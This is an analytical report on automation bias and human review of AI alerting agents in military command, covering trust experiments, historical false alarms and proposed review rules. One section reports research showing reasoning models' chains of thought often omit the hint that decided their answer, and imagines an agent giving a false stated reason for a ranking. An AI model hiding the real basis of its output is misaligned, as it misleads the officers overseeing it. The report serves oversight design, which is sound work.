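Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised for five rounds with feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each aircraft, and the image hid some of its features. The last five rounds were harder, and some of those images hid one of the three features completely.

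After most answers, participants received advice and could change their answer. In the remaining rounds, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having had "extensive testing and training" or still being tested. The advice was right or wrong at random.

Kahn and colleagues report several rates, which measure different things:

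| Measure | Cadets | Public | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed answer after advice (main text) | 6.5% | 11.6% | Unclear |
| Changed answer after advice (summary tables) | 14% | 23% | All rounds with advice |
| Followed wrong AI advice (raw count) | 3.9% | 9.0% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
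| "Rejected" right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% | Apparently all easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Kahn and colleagues give one set of switching rates in the main text and another in the summary tables, and do not reconcile them. The main-text rates for AI advice and human advice add up to roughly the figures in the tables, so each may be a share of all advised rounds, not just the rounds with that kind of adviser. Either way, cadets changed their answers much less often than the public did.

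The figures for following wrong advice come closer to measuring automation bias. They cover only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 rounds with AI advice, and the public in 143 of 1,592. Those totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. The adjusted estimates leave those rounds out and account for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI. Their 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

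*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes a stricter measure, which is how often wrong advice overturns a right first answer. The West Point counts allow a rough estimate of this because there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the wrong one must have started with the right one. If half the AI's advice was wrong and first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), cadets gave up a right answer about 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and the public about 35%. So the cadets' advantage may be larger than it appears from the published figures.

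But some of that advantage may come from skill. A score of 52% on a task with two possible answers is barely better than guessing, and a person who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely.

The figures for rejecting right advice are much less useful. If half the AI's advice was right, cadets received right advice in about 258 of the easier rounds, and the 229 recorded rejections would mean they refused it almost 90% of the time. That is hard to believe. The count almost certainly includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. They still conclude that both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted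 wrong advice, but these figures don't establish that. The near-identical rates could also hide a real difference, because cadets probably started with the right answer more often.

Cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). The public's rates barely differed, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were responding to a claim about testing. Kahn and colleagues see their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to trust a tested system more. But a supplier's claim might influence cadets in the same way.

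Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' results, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI and worried more about its dangers, but neither background in AI nor beliefs about it significantly predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis controlled for which group people belonged to. The three years between the surveys also matter, because AI chatbots became widely used in that time. Cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and 45% of those invited completed the survey, so more conscientious cadets may have been more likely to take part.

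The task also differed from a real watch in that nothing depended on the answers and participants judged one aircraft at a time, without competing alerts. They had to make a decision in every round, so the experiment could not show whether cadets would miss a threat that nobody had flagged. It is reasonable evidence that these cadets were harder to talk out of a right answer than the comparison group, but it provides little evidence of how they would supervise an agent.

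The comparison group came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), an earlier study of 9,000 adults. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it. If so, a short course on a new agent could leave officers more inclined to over-trust it than no course.

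That curve measures how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. The people with the most background may have switched less because they distrusted good advice, bad advice or both. The factors in the main analyses explained only about 2% of the variation in switching, so an officer's background in AI would poorly predict how that officer treats an alert.

Professional experience offers some protection. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Many of the others had paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, and those workers had little reason to check carefully. But in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from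 82% to 46% when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

### When explanations help and when they only persuade

Experiments give limited support to the idea that showing officers why the agent raised an alert lets them spot a bad reason. Suppliers still often offer explanations as the remedy for blind trust.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on AI advice that resembles an alert based on several sensors. In the experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were fairly priced, with advice from an AI system that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. The advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was not evidence that the advice was right.

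Participants treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, even though both came from the same model and could easily share a mistake. When they could see that the assessments agreed, they accepted correct advice 80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%, but caught only 25.0% of the AI's errors, down from 37.5%. Showing them that the assessments disagreed made almost no difference to either rate.

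Whether such a display is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. For every 100 cars on which the assessments agreed, the display led people to accept about 7 more right recommendations and catch about 3 fewer wrong ones. That is an improvement if both mistakes are equally serious. The display does net harm if accepting a wrong recommendation is more than about 2.2 times as serious as rejecting a right one. In the air-defence example, a miss is ten times as serious as a needless change in posture, so a display showing that two sensors both classify a contact as harmless could do more harm than good.

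The experiment had only eight wrongly assessed cars in each group, and the participants were not professional buyers, so the exact trade-off might not hold elsewhere. The participants also received no feedback, whereas an officer who learned over months that disagreement between sensors often meant trouble might make better use of it.

Mishra and colleagues also tested written explanations. These raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while the share of errors that people caught changed little, from 40.0% to 37.7%. Overall accuracy improved because people more often followed an adviser that was usually right, not because they became better at recognising its errors.

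A more persuasive explanation may not improve accuracy. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model increased reliance on the AI without making decisions more accurate on average. When the explanations were persuasive, fewer participants outperformed the AI, and decision times were longer and varied more. On a busy watch, longer and less predictable reviews would lengthen the queue of alerts.

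*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. For example, an alert might say that a boat stopped transmitting at 02:10 and turned towards the carrier, with links to the radar track and the last transmission. The officer could check that in seconds, but could not check an alert that cites only "a pattern consistent with hostile intent".

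The form of an explanation can also affect how much people rely on the AI. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave radiologists heatmaps showing which parts of a mammogram had influenced the AI. According to Romeo and Conti, the maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. A box drawn around a suspicious boat could have the same effect on an officer watching drone video.

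*AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in text. Causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was unreliable, and people were more likely to question it when its picture and text conflicted. Conflict between sources had no such effect in the used-car experiment. This may be because a contradiction within an explanation looks like a mistake, while people may expect photographs and specifications to disagree sometimes.

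The length of an explanation does not reliably predict whether it will help. In experiments reviewed by Romeo and Conti, very simple explanations misled psychiatrists the most when the AI was wrong, while complex ones overloaded people choosing job candidates. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make users more accepting of a system but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Getting people to check the evidence themselves is more promising.

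### Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones

All of this assumes that the explanation describes what produced the alert. In a white paper, Scale AI promotes "chain-of-thought reasoning" as one of the features that will make its alerting system a trusted partner. A chain of thought is text that a language model generates to work through a problem before answering. In the same paper, the company warns that when a language model is wrong, its outputs "can be persuasive but often aren't auditable". That warning is about earlier chatbots, and the company argues that better design, verification and testing can manage the problem in agents.

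A model's chain of thought can leave out what decided its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that changed it.

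Those models are now old, and a quiz is very different from a watch, so the percentages should not be applied to an alerting agent. The same problem could still arise, though. An alert might give a boat's steady course as the reason for its low ranking, when the deciding factor was a "fishing boat" label that an earlier watch had left in the agent's memory. An officer who checked the course would find it steady and trust the bad ranking more.

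Testers can check a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. If the boat keeps its rank when they give the agent a record with an erratic course, the steady course probably did not decide the rank. An officer on watch has no time for such tests, so the officer can confirm that the facts in an alert are true but not that they determined its rank.

The agent may also rely too heavily on other software. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether language models that audit computer code rely too much on another program's assurances. An alerting agent might similarly accept a fusion program's classification without question and then write a convincing explanation for it. If the classification were wrong, the officer would have to see the original sensor data to discover the mistake.

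### Rejecting good advice

The opposite failure to over-trust is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an automated system's advice when it is correct or more reliable than the alternative. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew rejected correct output from the ship's Aegis system before shooting down an airliner in 1988.

False alarms are a common cause of aversion, but first impressions also affect how much people rely on a system. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues, people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors than those who saw its weaknesses first, who underestimated what it could do. A supplier's demonstration usually shows a system at its best, which could encourage over-trust. If the agent then performs badly in its first week on a ship, the crew may stop using it.

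An officer who is sceptical of AI may still follow its advice. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from AI, but relied on it anyway. A headquarters that surveys its officers and finds them sceptical of AI therefore cannot assume that they are checking alerts properly.

Over-trust and aversion can also occur in the same person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied decisions about whether to renew teachers' contracts and found that people followed an algorithm more readily when its advice matched their stereotypes. Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers and also found that prior judgement mattered more than any general deference to the machine. An officer who expects an attack might accept a weak alert that an object is a hostile drone but dismiss a well-supported assessment that it is a flock of birds. Training this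 officer to be more sceptical of AI in general could prevent the first mistake but make the second more likely.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Remedies for over-reliance fall into two groups, according to *Show me the evidence* (2026). One group gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them understand how reliable the system is. The experiments in Romeo and Conti's review include tests of both:

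| Remedy | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it | 199 people choosing substitute ingredients | They followed wrong advice less often but liked the system less |
| Explain the answer so that it is easier to check | 731 people solving mazes | Over-reliance fell under some conditions |
| Teach people about the subject of the decision | 40 students assessing loans | They relied less on wrong advice |
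| Warn people that the system makes errors | 93 people choosing job candidates | They checked more thoroughly |
| Stress personal responsibility | The same 93 people | No significant effect on checking |
| Give people feedback to calibrate their trust | 160 students managing uncrewed vehicles | No improvement |

A larger experiment also supports reducing the effort of checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort and when they viewed AI more favourably. If rejecting an alert means filling in a form while approving it takes one click, officers will probably approve some alerts they should reject.

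The result on personal responsibility is awkward for military policy, which relies heavily on holding commanders accountable. Accountability has other purposes, and 93 people choosing job candidates may not behave like officers whose careers are at stake. Still, telling officers they are responsible for a decision does not give them the time or evidence to check it.

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is among the best-supported remedies for over-trust, but it has side effects. Cabitza and colleagues tested it on doctors reading scans and heart traces. Some doctors who gave their own diagnosis first stuck to it when the AI's advice differed, while others became complacent when it matched. Doctors who saw the advice first were more accurate overall but more easily misled when it was wrong. A military force that used this remedy for every alert might reduce over-trust in the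 AI but increase aversion to it.

The remedy also takes time. In the queue example with 10 alerts an hour, adding 1 minute to each 5-minute review would fill the officer's whole hour, and the backlog would keep growing. With only 6 alerts an hour, the extra minute would raise the average time to a decision from 10 minutes to 15. A headquarters could apply the remedy to every alert on the quieter watch, but on the busier watch only to alerts that might lead to a change in posture.

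Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that repeated deference to AI will erode commanders' judgement. They want military academies to have officers write down the reasoning behind their decisions, practise challenging AI recommendations, and keep non-digital methods as a fallback. Practice in challenging recommendations resembles the remedies that get people to weigh evidence. Writing down their reasoning might help officers in the same way if they do it before they see the agent's view. If they do it afterwards, they could copy the agent's explanation.

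None of the remedies in the table deals directly with omission, because an officer cannot form a view about a contact that never appears. One option is to show officers some of the contacts that the agent did not flag. But in the example with 2,000 contacts a day, an officer who checked one random unflagged contact every hour, day and night, would find a missed threat only about once every two years. Checking contacts just below the alert threshold should find more if the agent's estimates are roughly right, but it would not find a threat that the agent had confidently classified as a fishing boat.

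## False alarms that reached commanders

Real false alarms can show what armed forces do with a wrong warning, although none of the well-documented ones came from an alerting agent. Experiments on over-trust can't show this because the participants are mostly students or doctors at a screen.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which relied on four anonymous sources.

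An analyst at Special Operations Command had written the report with the help of a chatbot. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), which summarises CNN's findings, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The false alarm came from a person who used AI and accepted its answer, not from an alerting agent.

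All four sources said the military planned to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and one other source said military aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding. One source said the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The claim about war is that source's judgement, since nobody knows how China would have responded.

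CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, points out that the public also doesn't know how the error was discovered. Officials may have compared the report with the manifest, questioned the analyst or noticed something odd in the text. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

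The sources gave no timeline either. But a cargo ship moves slowly, and the military had time to launch aircraft and ready a boarding team, so somebody probably had hours to check the manifest.

The report's format may have discouraged checks. Schuler's *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (2026) notes that the report looked like any conventional intelligence product, and that the military has no single standard for verifying what AI generates. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that CNN's sources also said comparable errors had happened before, but it gives no details.

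### NORAD's false missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a declassified White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning system, which automatically passed it to other command centres.

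The attack looked realistic, and NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise it as false. But some satellite and radar data also went directly to the Pentagon's command centre and to Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers. Within a minute, officers at both could see signs that this was not a real mass attack, as the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD took eight minutes to give its own assessment.

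NORAD had immediately launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown assured Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that the Pentagon was reviewing its procedures for launching the other aircraft. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

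The next serious false warning came from a faulty chip. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Staff phoned NORAD, where officers saw no missiles. Standing instructions nevertheless required the duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) sets out the timing:

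| Time after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| Under 2 minutes | Strategic Air Command ordered crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 minutes | Its display began showing 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's display began showing 200 |
| 32 minutes | Senior officers ended their conference on the threat |
| 33 minutes | Strategic Air Command ended its alert |

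The chip was inserting the digit 2 at random into messages that should have contained only zeros. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so its officers couldn't see the false messages their computer was sending.

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated false missile warnings for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the data showed different attacks at different command posts.

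The process for resolving the alarm then caused another movement of forces. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. The conference automatically triggered preparations to launch Pacific Command's airborne command post, which took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack.

Three days later, NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and reproduced it. Bomber crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes. Technicians had installed a software fix after the first incident, but it didn't catch the second.

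Hart and Goldwater defended the early bomber alert because missiles from submarines could leave the aircraft only minutes to escape, and starting a bomber's engines does not send it to attack. Strategic Air Command still changed the rule. Under most conditions, the duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. Both sets of data were on the same display boards, so this check would have taken very little time.

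Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, told a story in his memoirs that shows how little time the president might have had. At 3 a.m. an aide phoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then phoned again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation, when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, though the hour fits the June alarm better.

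Smaller alarms were routine. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences between January 1979 and June 1980 in which officers evaluated detections of possible threats to North America. None of the detections was an attack. That experience helps officers doubt a false warning, but Brown worried that it could also lead them to ignore a real one.

He told Carter that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible action. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured, according to the National Security Archive. Sagan argued that officials might have gone further if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. Reporters also asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and start their own, and a US defence official could not promise that they wouldn't.

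### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow. Tension was high because the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). The satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

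Petrov later said his main reason was that a real American attack would have involved a barrage of missiles, not five, according to Physics Today. He also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar would have detected real missiles some minutes later, and it showed nothing. He therefore seems to have formed his view before he had independent evidence.

Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false, mainly because he expected a real attack to be massive. That reasoning would not have identified the 1979 false alarm at NORAD, in which a test scenario showed a mass attack.

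It is unclear how far Soviet forces reacted. It is also disputed whether Soviet leaders would have launched missiles because of a warning alone, as the popular belief that Petrov saved the world assumes.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civilian and military planes. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter descending towards them, and Captain Will Rogers had two missiles fired at it about seven minutes after take-off.

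The USS Vincennes' Aegis system had tracked Iran Air Flight 655 correctly. The Navy's inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), found that the crew had misinterpreted data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. This finding does not support Kahn and colleagues' treatment of the case as algorithm aversion, because misreading a display is different from deciding to distrust it.

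The first official account contained the same errors. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane was outside its normal air corridor, diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet at more than 500 mph. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported Fogarty's finding that the plane was inside the corridor, at 10,000 feet and climbing, with a speed of 400 to 475 mph.

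Two checks could have helped. The inquiry faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The second check came too late to change the outcome. USS Sides, a nearby ship that was also tracking the plane, judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

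Crowe said Captain Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane had not come to join the battle. With only minutes to decide, Rogers took the lack of that evidence as enough reason to fire.

A crew that learns of a mistake still needs someone to order a cease-fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American jet after mistaking it for an anti-ship missile. An officer in the carrier group saw tracks marked as friendly, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes, according to *Five minutes of chaos* in the Air Force Times.

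### The Minab school strike, 2026

On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab. According to Keating, it killed more than 150 people, most of them children. This was a targeting error, not a false warning, but it raises the same problem of who checks information before forces act on it.

US Central Command reportedly created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. Military Times attributes this to CNN's sources, who had heard preliminary findings, and says that whether a person verified the target became a central question. A later Decoder article, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: staff missed an analyst's note, and military computer systems did not exchange information.

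News reports agree that the military used Maven in the campaign, which hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. They do not establish that AI selected the school or that it caused the staff to miss the note, though a list of 1,000 targets leaves little time to check each one. Palantir has since changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation, according to a Bloomberg report that Keating cites. That would address the problem of old data, but it does not show what Maven did that day.

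### Which checks used independent evidence

The NORAD officers had the best check because they could compare the warning with sensors that the faulty computer did not control. On the Vincennes, the captain depended on people who were repeating a misread altitude to one another, so the additional reports gave him no more evidence than the first.

| Case | What forces did before anyone established the error | What exposed it, or could have | Was that evidence independent of the warning? |
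|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Reportedly launched aircraft and prepared to board | A closer look at the report | Unknown |
| NORAD, 1979 | Launched fighters | Satellites and radars | Yes |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Started bomber engines | Satellites, radars and conflicting displays | Yes |
| Petrov, 1983 | Unclear | The small number of missiles, then ground radar | The radar was |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Fired two missiles | The ship's own display, or data from USS Sides | Only the data from USS Sides |

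The ship case is hard to classify. If officials only reread the report and learned that a chatbot had helped write it, they had reason to doubt the claim but no evidence about the cargo. They presumably had to go back to the manifest or find another source to know that the chatbot was wrong. The report drew on open sources and signals intelligence, which may have made it look well supported, but one chatbot had interpreted all of it, so a single mistake could undermine the whole conclusion.

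Rereading catches errors best when they look strange. The faulty chip produced numbers that kept changing and differed between command posts, so officers could tell from the displays alone that something was wrong. The 1979 test scenario looked like a real attack, and the chatbot's answer looked like an ordinary intelligence report. A language model's mistakes will probably look plausible more often than strange.

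Time pressure justifies some of these early movements better than others. Bomber crews might have had only minutes to get away, and the crews of June 1980 could shut their engines down again. Rogers also had only minutes, but he could not undo a missile strike. The officials planning to board the Chinese ship seem to have had the most time, and an armed boarding would have been hard to undo. The ship may have been close to a port where the cargo would have disappeared, but no source has reported this.

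### Bad intelligence before AI

Commanders acted on bad information long before chatbots existed, as most of the cases above show. Language models were not involved when Flight 655's altitude was misread or when a test scenario was loaded into NORAD's computers. If staff did miss an analyst's note about the school in Minab, that is also an old kind of mistake. A critic could fairly call the ship case a careless analyst's error that happened to involve new software.

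Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts part of this. "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers," she told Keating. Such officers don't explain how uncertain their data are and may not ask where the data came from. But she thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of the evidence behind it.

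The ship case fits her description. Without the chatbot, the analyst would have had to read the manifest, search the intercepts and work out what the cargo was, and might have noticed a gap along the way. The second use of AI then made the result look official with little effort. Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but we can't be sure without knowing what evidence the analyst could have checked and whether they looked at any of it.

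On 16 September, two days before CNN published its story, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI informs. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that AI shortens the time available to intervene. The ship case supports the first point better than the second. Human review failed when an analyst approved the chatbot's answer and again when commanders accepted the analyst's report, but nothing published suggests that any of them was short of time. Review worked at a later stage, when people stopped the operation.

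AI could also prevent some of these errors. Software that compared every target with recent imagery might have detected the school in Minab, and software that compared spoken reports with the Aegis data might have alerted Rogers that the plane was climbing. Whether AI makes bad intelligence more common overall depends on how often AI-assisted reports are wrong compared with ordinary ones, and on how far the errors in each spread before somebody notices them. The US military has not published figures for either.

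## What review is needed before an agent retasks assets or changes posture

Officers at NORAD caught their false warnings because they had a few minutes to check them against a second source of data. Officers on watch couldn't do this for every suggestion an agent makes, so a force has to choose which actions need human review and what the reviewer must check. Existing doctrine specifies which officers may move a sensor or raise an alert state, but not how they should check a machine's reasons for recommending it.

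One option is to require review of every recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, does this with a mandatory human-approval gate, which holds a proposed action until a person has made a defined check. The rule is easy to understand, but it arguably covers surveillance cameras, and an officer who had to approve every camera movement would have little time left for decisions that could start a fight.

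### Sorting actions by their effects

A more selective rule could sort actions by four features: whether the force can undo the action, what it leaves uncovered, whether an adversary will see it and react, and how much time there is. This sorting is original analysis, not military doctrine, and a commander might change the entries for a particular place.

| Action | Can the force undo it? | What does it leave uncovered? | Will an adversary see it? | Time available | Suggested control |
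|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera | Yes, in seconds | The camera's previous view | Rarely | Often seconds | Automatic, within set limits |
| Divert a drone from another unit | The drone can return, but the other unit has lost its cover for that time | The other unit's area | Sometimes | Usually minutes | A person with authority over both tasks |
| Switch on a silent radar | The crew can switch it off but cannot take back the signal | Little, though it reveals the radar's position | Yes, if listening | Seconds to minutes | A person, or limits set in advance for an attack |
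| Raise an air-defence state | On paper, yes, but the opponent may already have reacted | Little at first, but crews tire | Probably, through the movements it causes | Minutes to hours | The commander responsible for posture |

Automatic permission to turn cameras should exclude any camera whose view no other sensor covers. Turning the only camera on a harbour entrance, for example, leaves a gap, and an adversary who learned that the agent could turn it without review could send a decoy boat to draw it away.

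A retasked drone can return within minutes, but by then the unit that lost it may have driven down a road it believed the drone was still watching. Before the drone moves, the agent should therefore warn the unit losing it and ask for approval from whoever has authority over both tasks.

Once an opponent has learned from a radar's signal where the radar is, and perhaps how it works, switching it off does not undo the harm. Raising the alert state also has lasting effects, because crews kept at short notice overnight for a false alarm will be less alert the next day.

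### How a defensive move can look like preparation for attack

Many steps that protect a force from attack are also steps it would take before attacking. A radar that tracks an incoming bomber can also guide a missile towards an aircraft on routine patrol, and missile crews at high readiness can fire sooner whether they are defending or attacking. The opponent detects the radar signal or the crews' movement but doesn't know about the alert that prompted it, so it has to guess the reason.

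Two sides can describe the use of a radar very differently, as a dispute between Japan and China shows. On 6 December 2025, Chinese J-15 fighters from the aircraft carrier Liaoning intermittently illuminated Japanese F-15s with radar, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025). The first incident lasted about three minutes and the second about half an hour. The Japanese pilots were guarding against an intrusion into Japan's airspace, so they too were making a move their government considered defensive.

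Fighter radars generally have a search mode, which follows many targets over a wide area, and a fire-control mode, which tracks one precisely enough to aim a weapon (Naval News, *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets*, 2025). A pilot whose aircraft detects a fire-control signal knows that a shot could follow but not whether anyone intends to fire. Japan called the alleged radar lock-on dangerous and protested. China denied wrongdoing and accused Japan of stoking tensions (Caixin Global, *China Rejects Japan's Protest Over Alleged Radar Lock-On Incident*, 2025).

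In war, a pilot being tracked by a missile radar may fire on it before finding out whose it is. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the radar of an American Patriot missile battery locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured no one, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. One expert told the newspaper that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have thought it was Iraqi.

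Both cases involved radars locking on to particular aircraft, which is more threatening than a radar that starts searching the sky. The cases are weaker evidence about alert states, because a warning condition is an internal message. An opponent learns of it mainly from what follows, such as fighters taking off, radars starting to transmit or a burst of radio traffic. A commander can therefore sometimes prepare quietly, for example by calling crews back from a meal without moving any launchers. An agent that recommends a posture change should offer the least visible version that would meet the threat.

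The opponent's reaction can also mislead the agent. Suppose an agent wrongly flags a possible attack and the force switches on its radars in response. The opponent sees this and puts its missile crews on alert. The agent detects the new activity and raises its estimate of the likelihood of an attack, treating a response to the force's own move as confirmation of the original warning. The reviewer should therefore be able to see which observations came before the force's last visible move and which came after.

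A commander may want an opponent to see that the force is ready, in the hope of deterring an attack. The posture change is then a message to another government's armed forces, which is a good reason for a person to make the decision.

### When review is worth its delay

Review can stop wrong actions, but it also delays right ones. Suppose an agent proposes an action that the force can take at once or have a person check first. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, r the share of wrong actions that review would catch, C the harm from a wrong action, and L the loss from the delay if the threat is real.

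The threat is unreal with probability 1 − p. Acting at once would then cost C, and the review prevents a share r of that cost, so on average it saves (1 − p) × r × C. The threat is real with probability p, and the delay then costs L, so on average the review loses p × L. Review is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × r × C > p × L

This rule is original analysis, and the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose an independent second sensor has confirmed an alert, which had a 47% chance of being real in the earlier example, and the reviewer catches 80% of wrong actions. The unit of harm is one needless camera turn.

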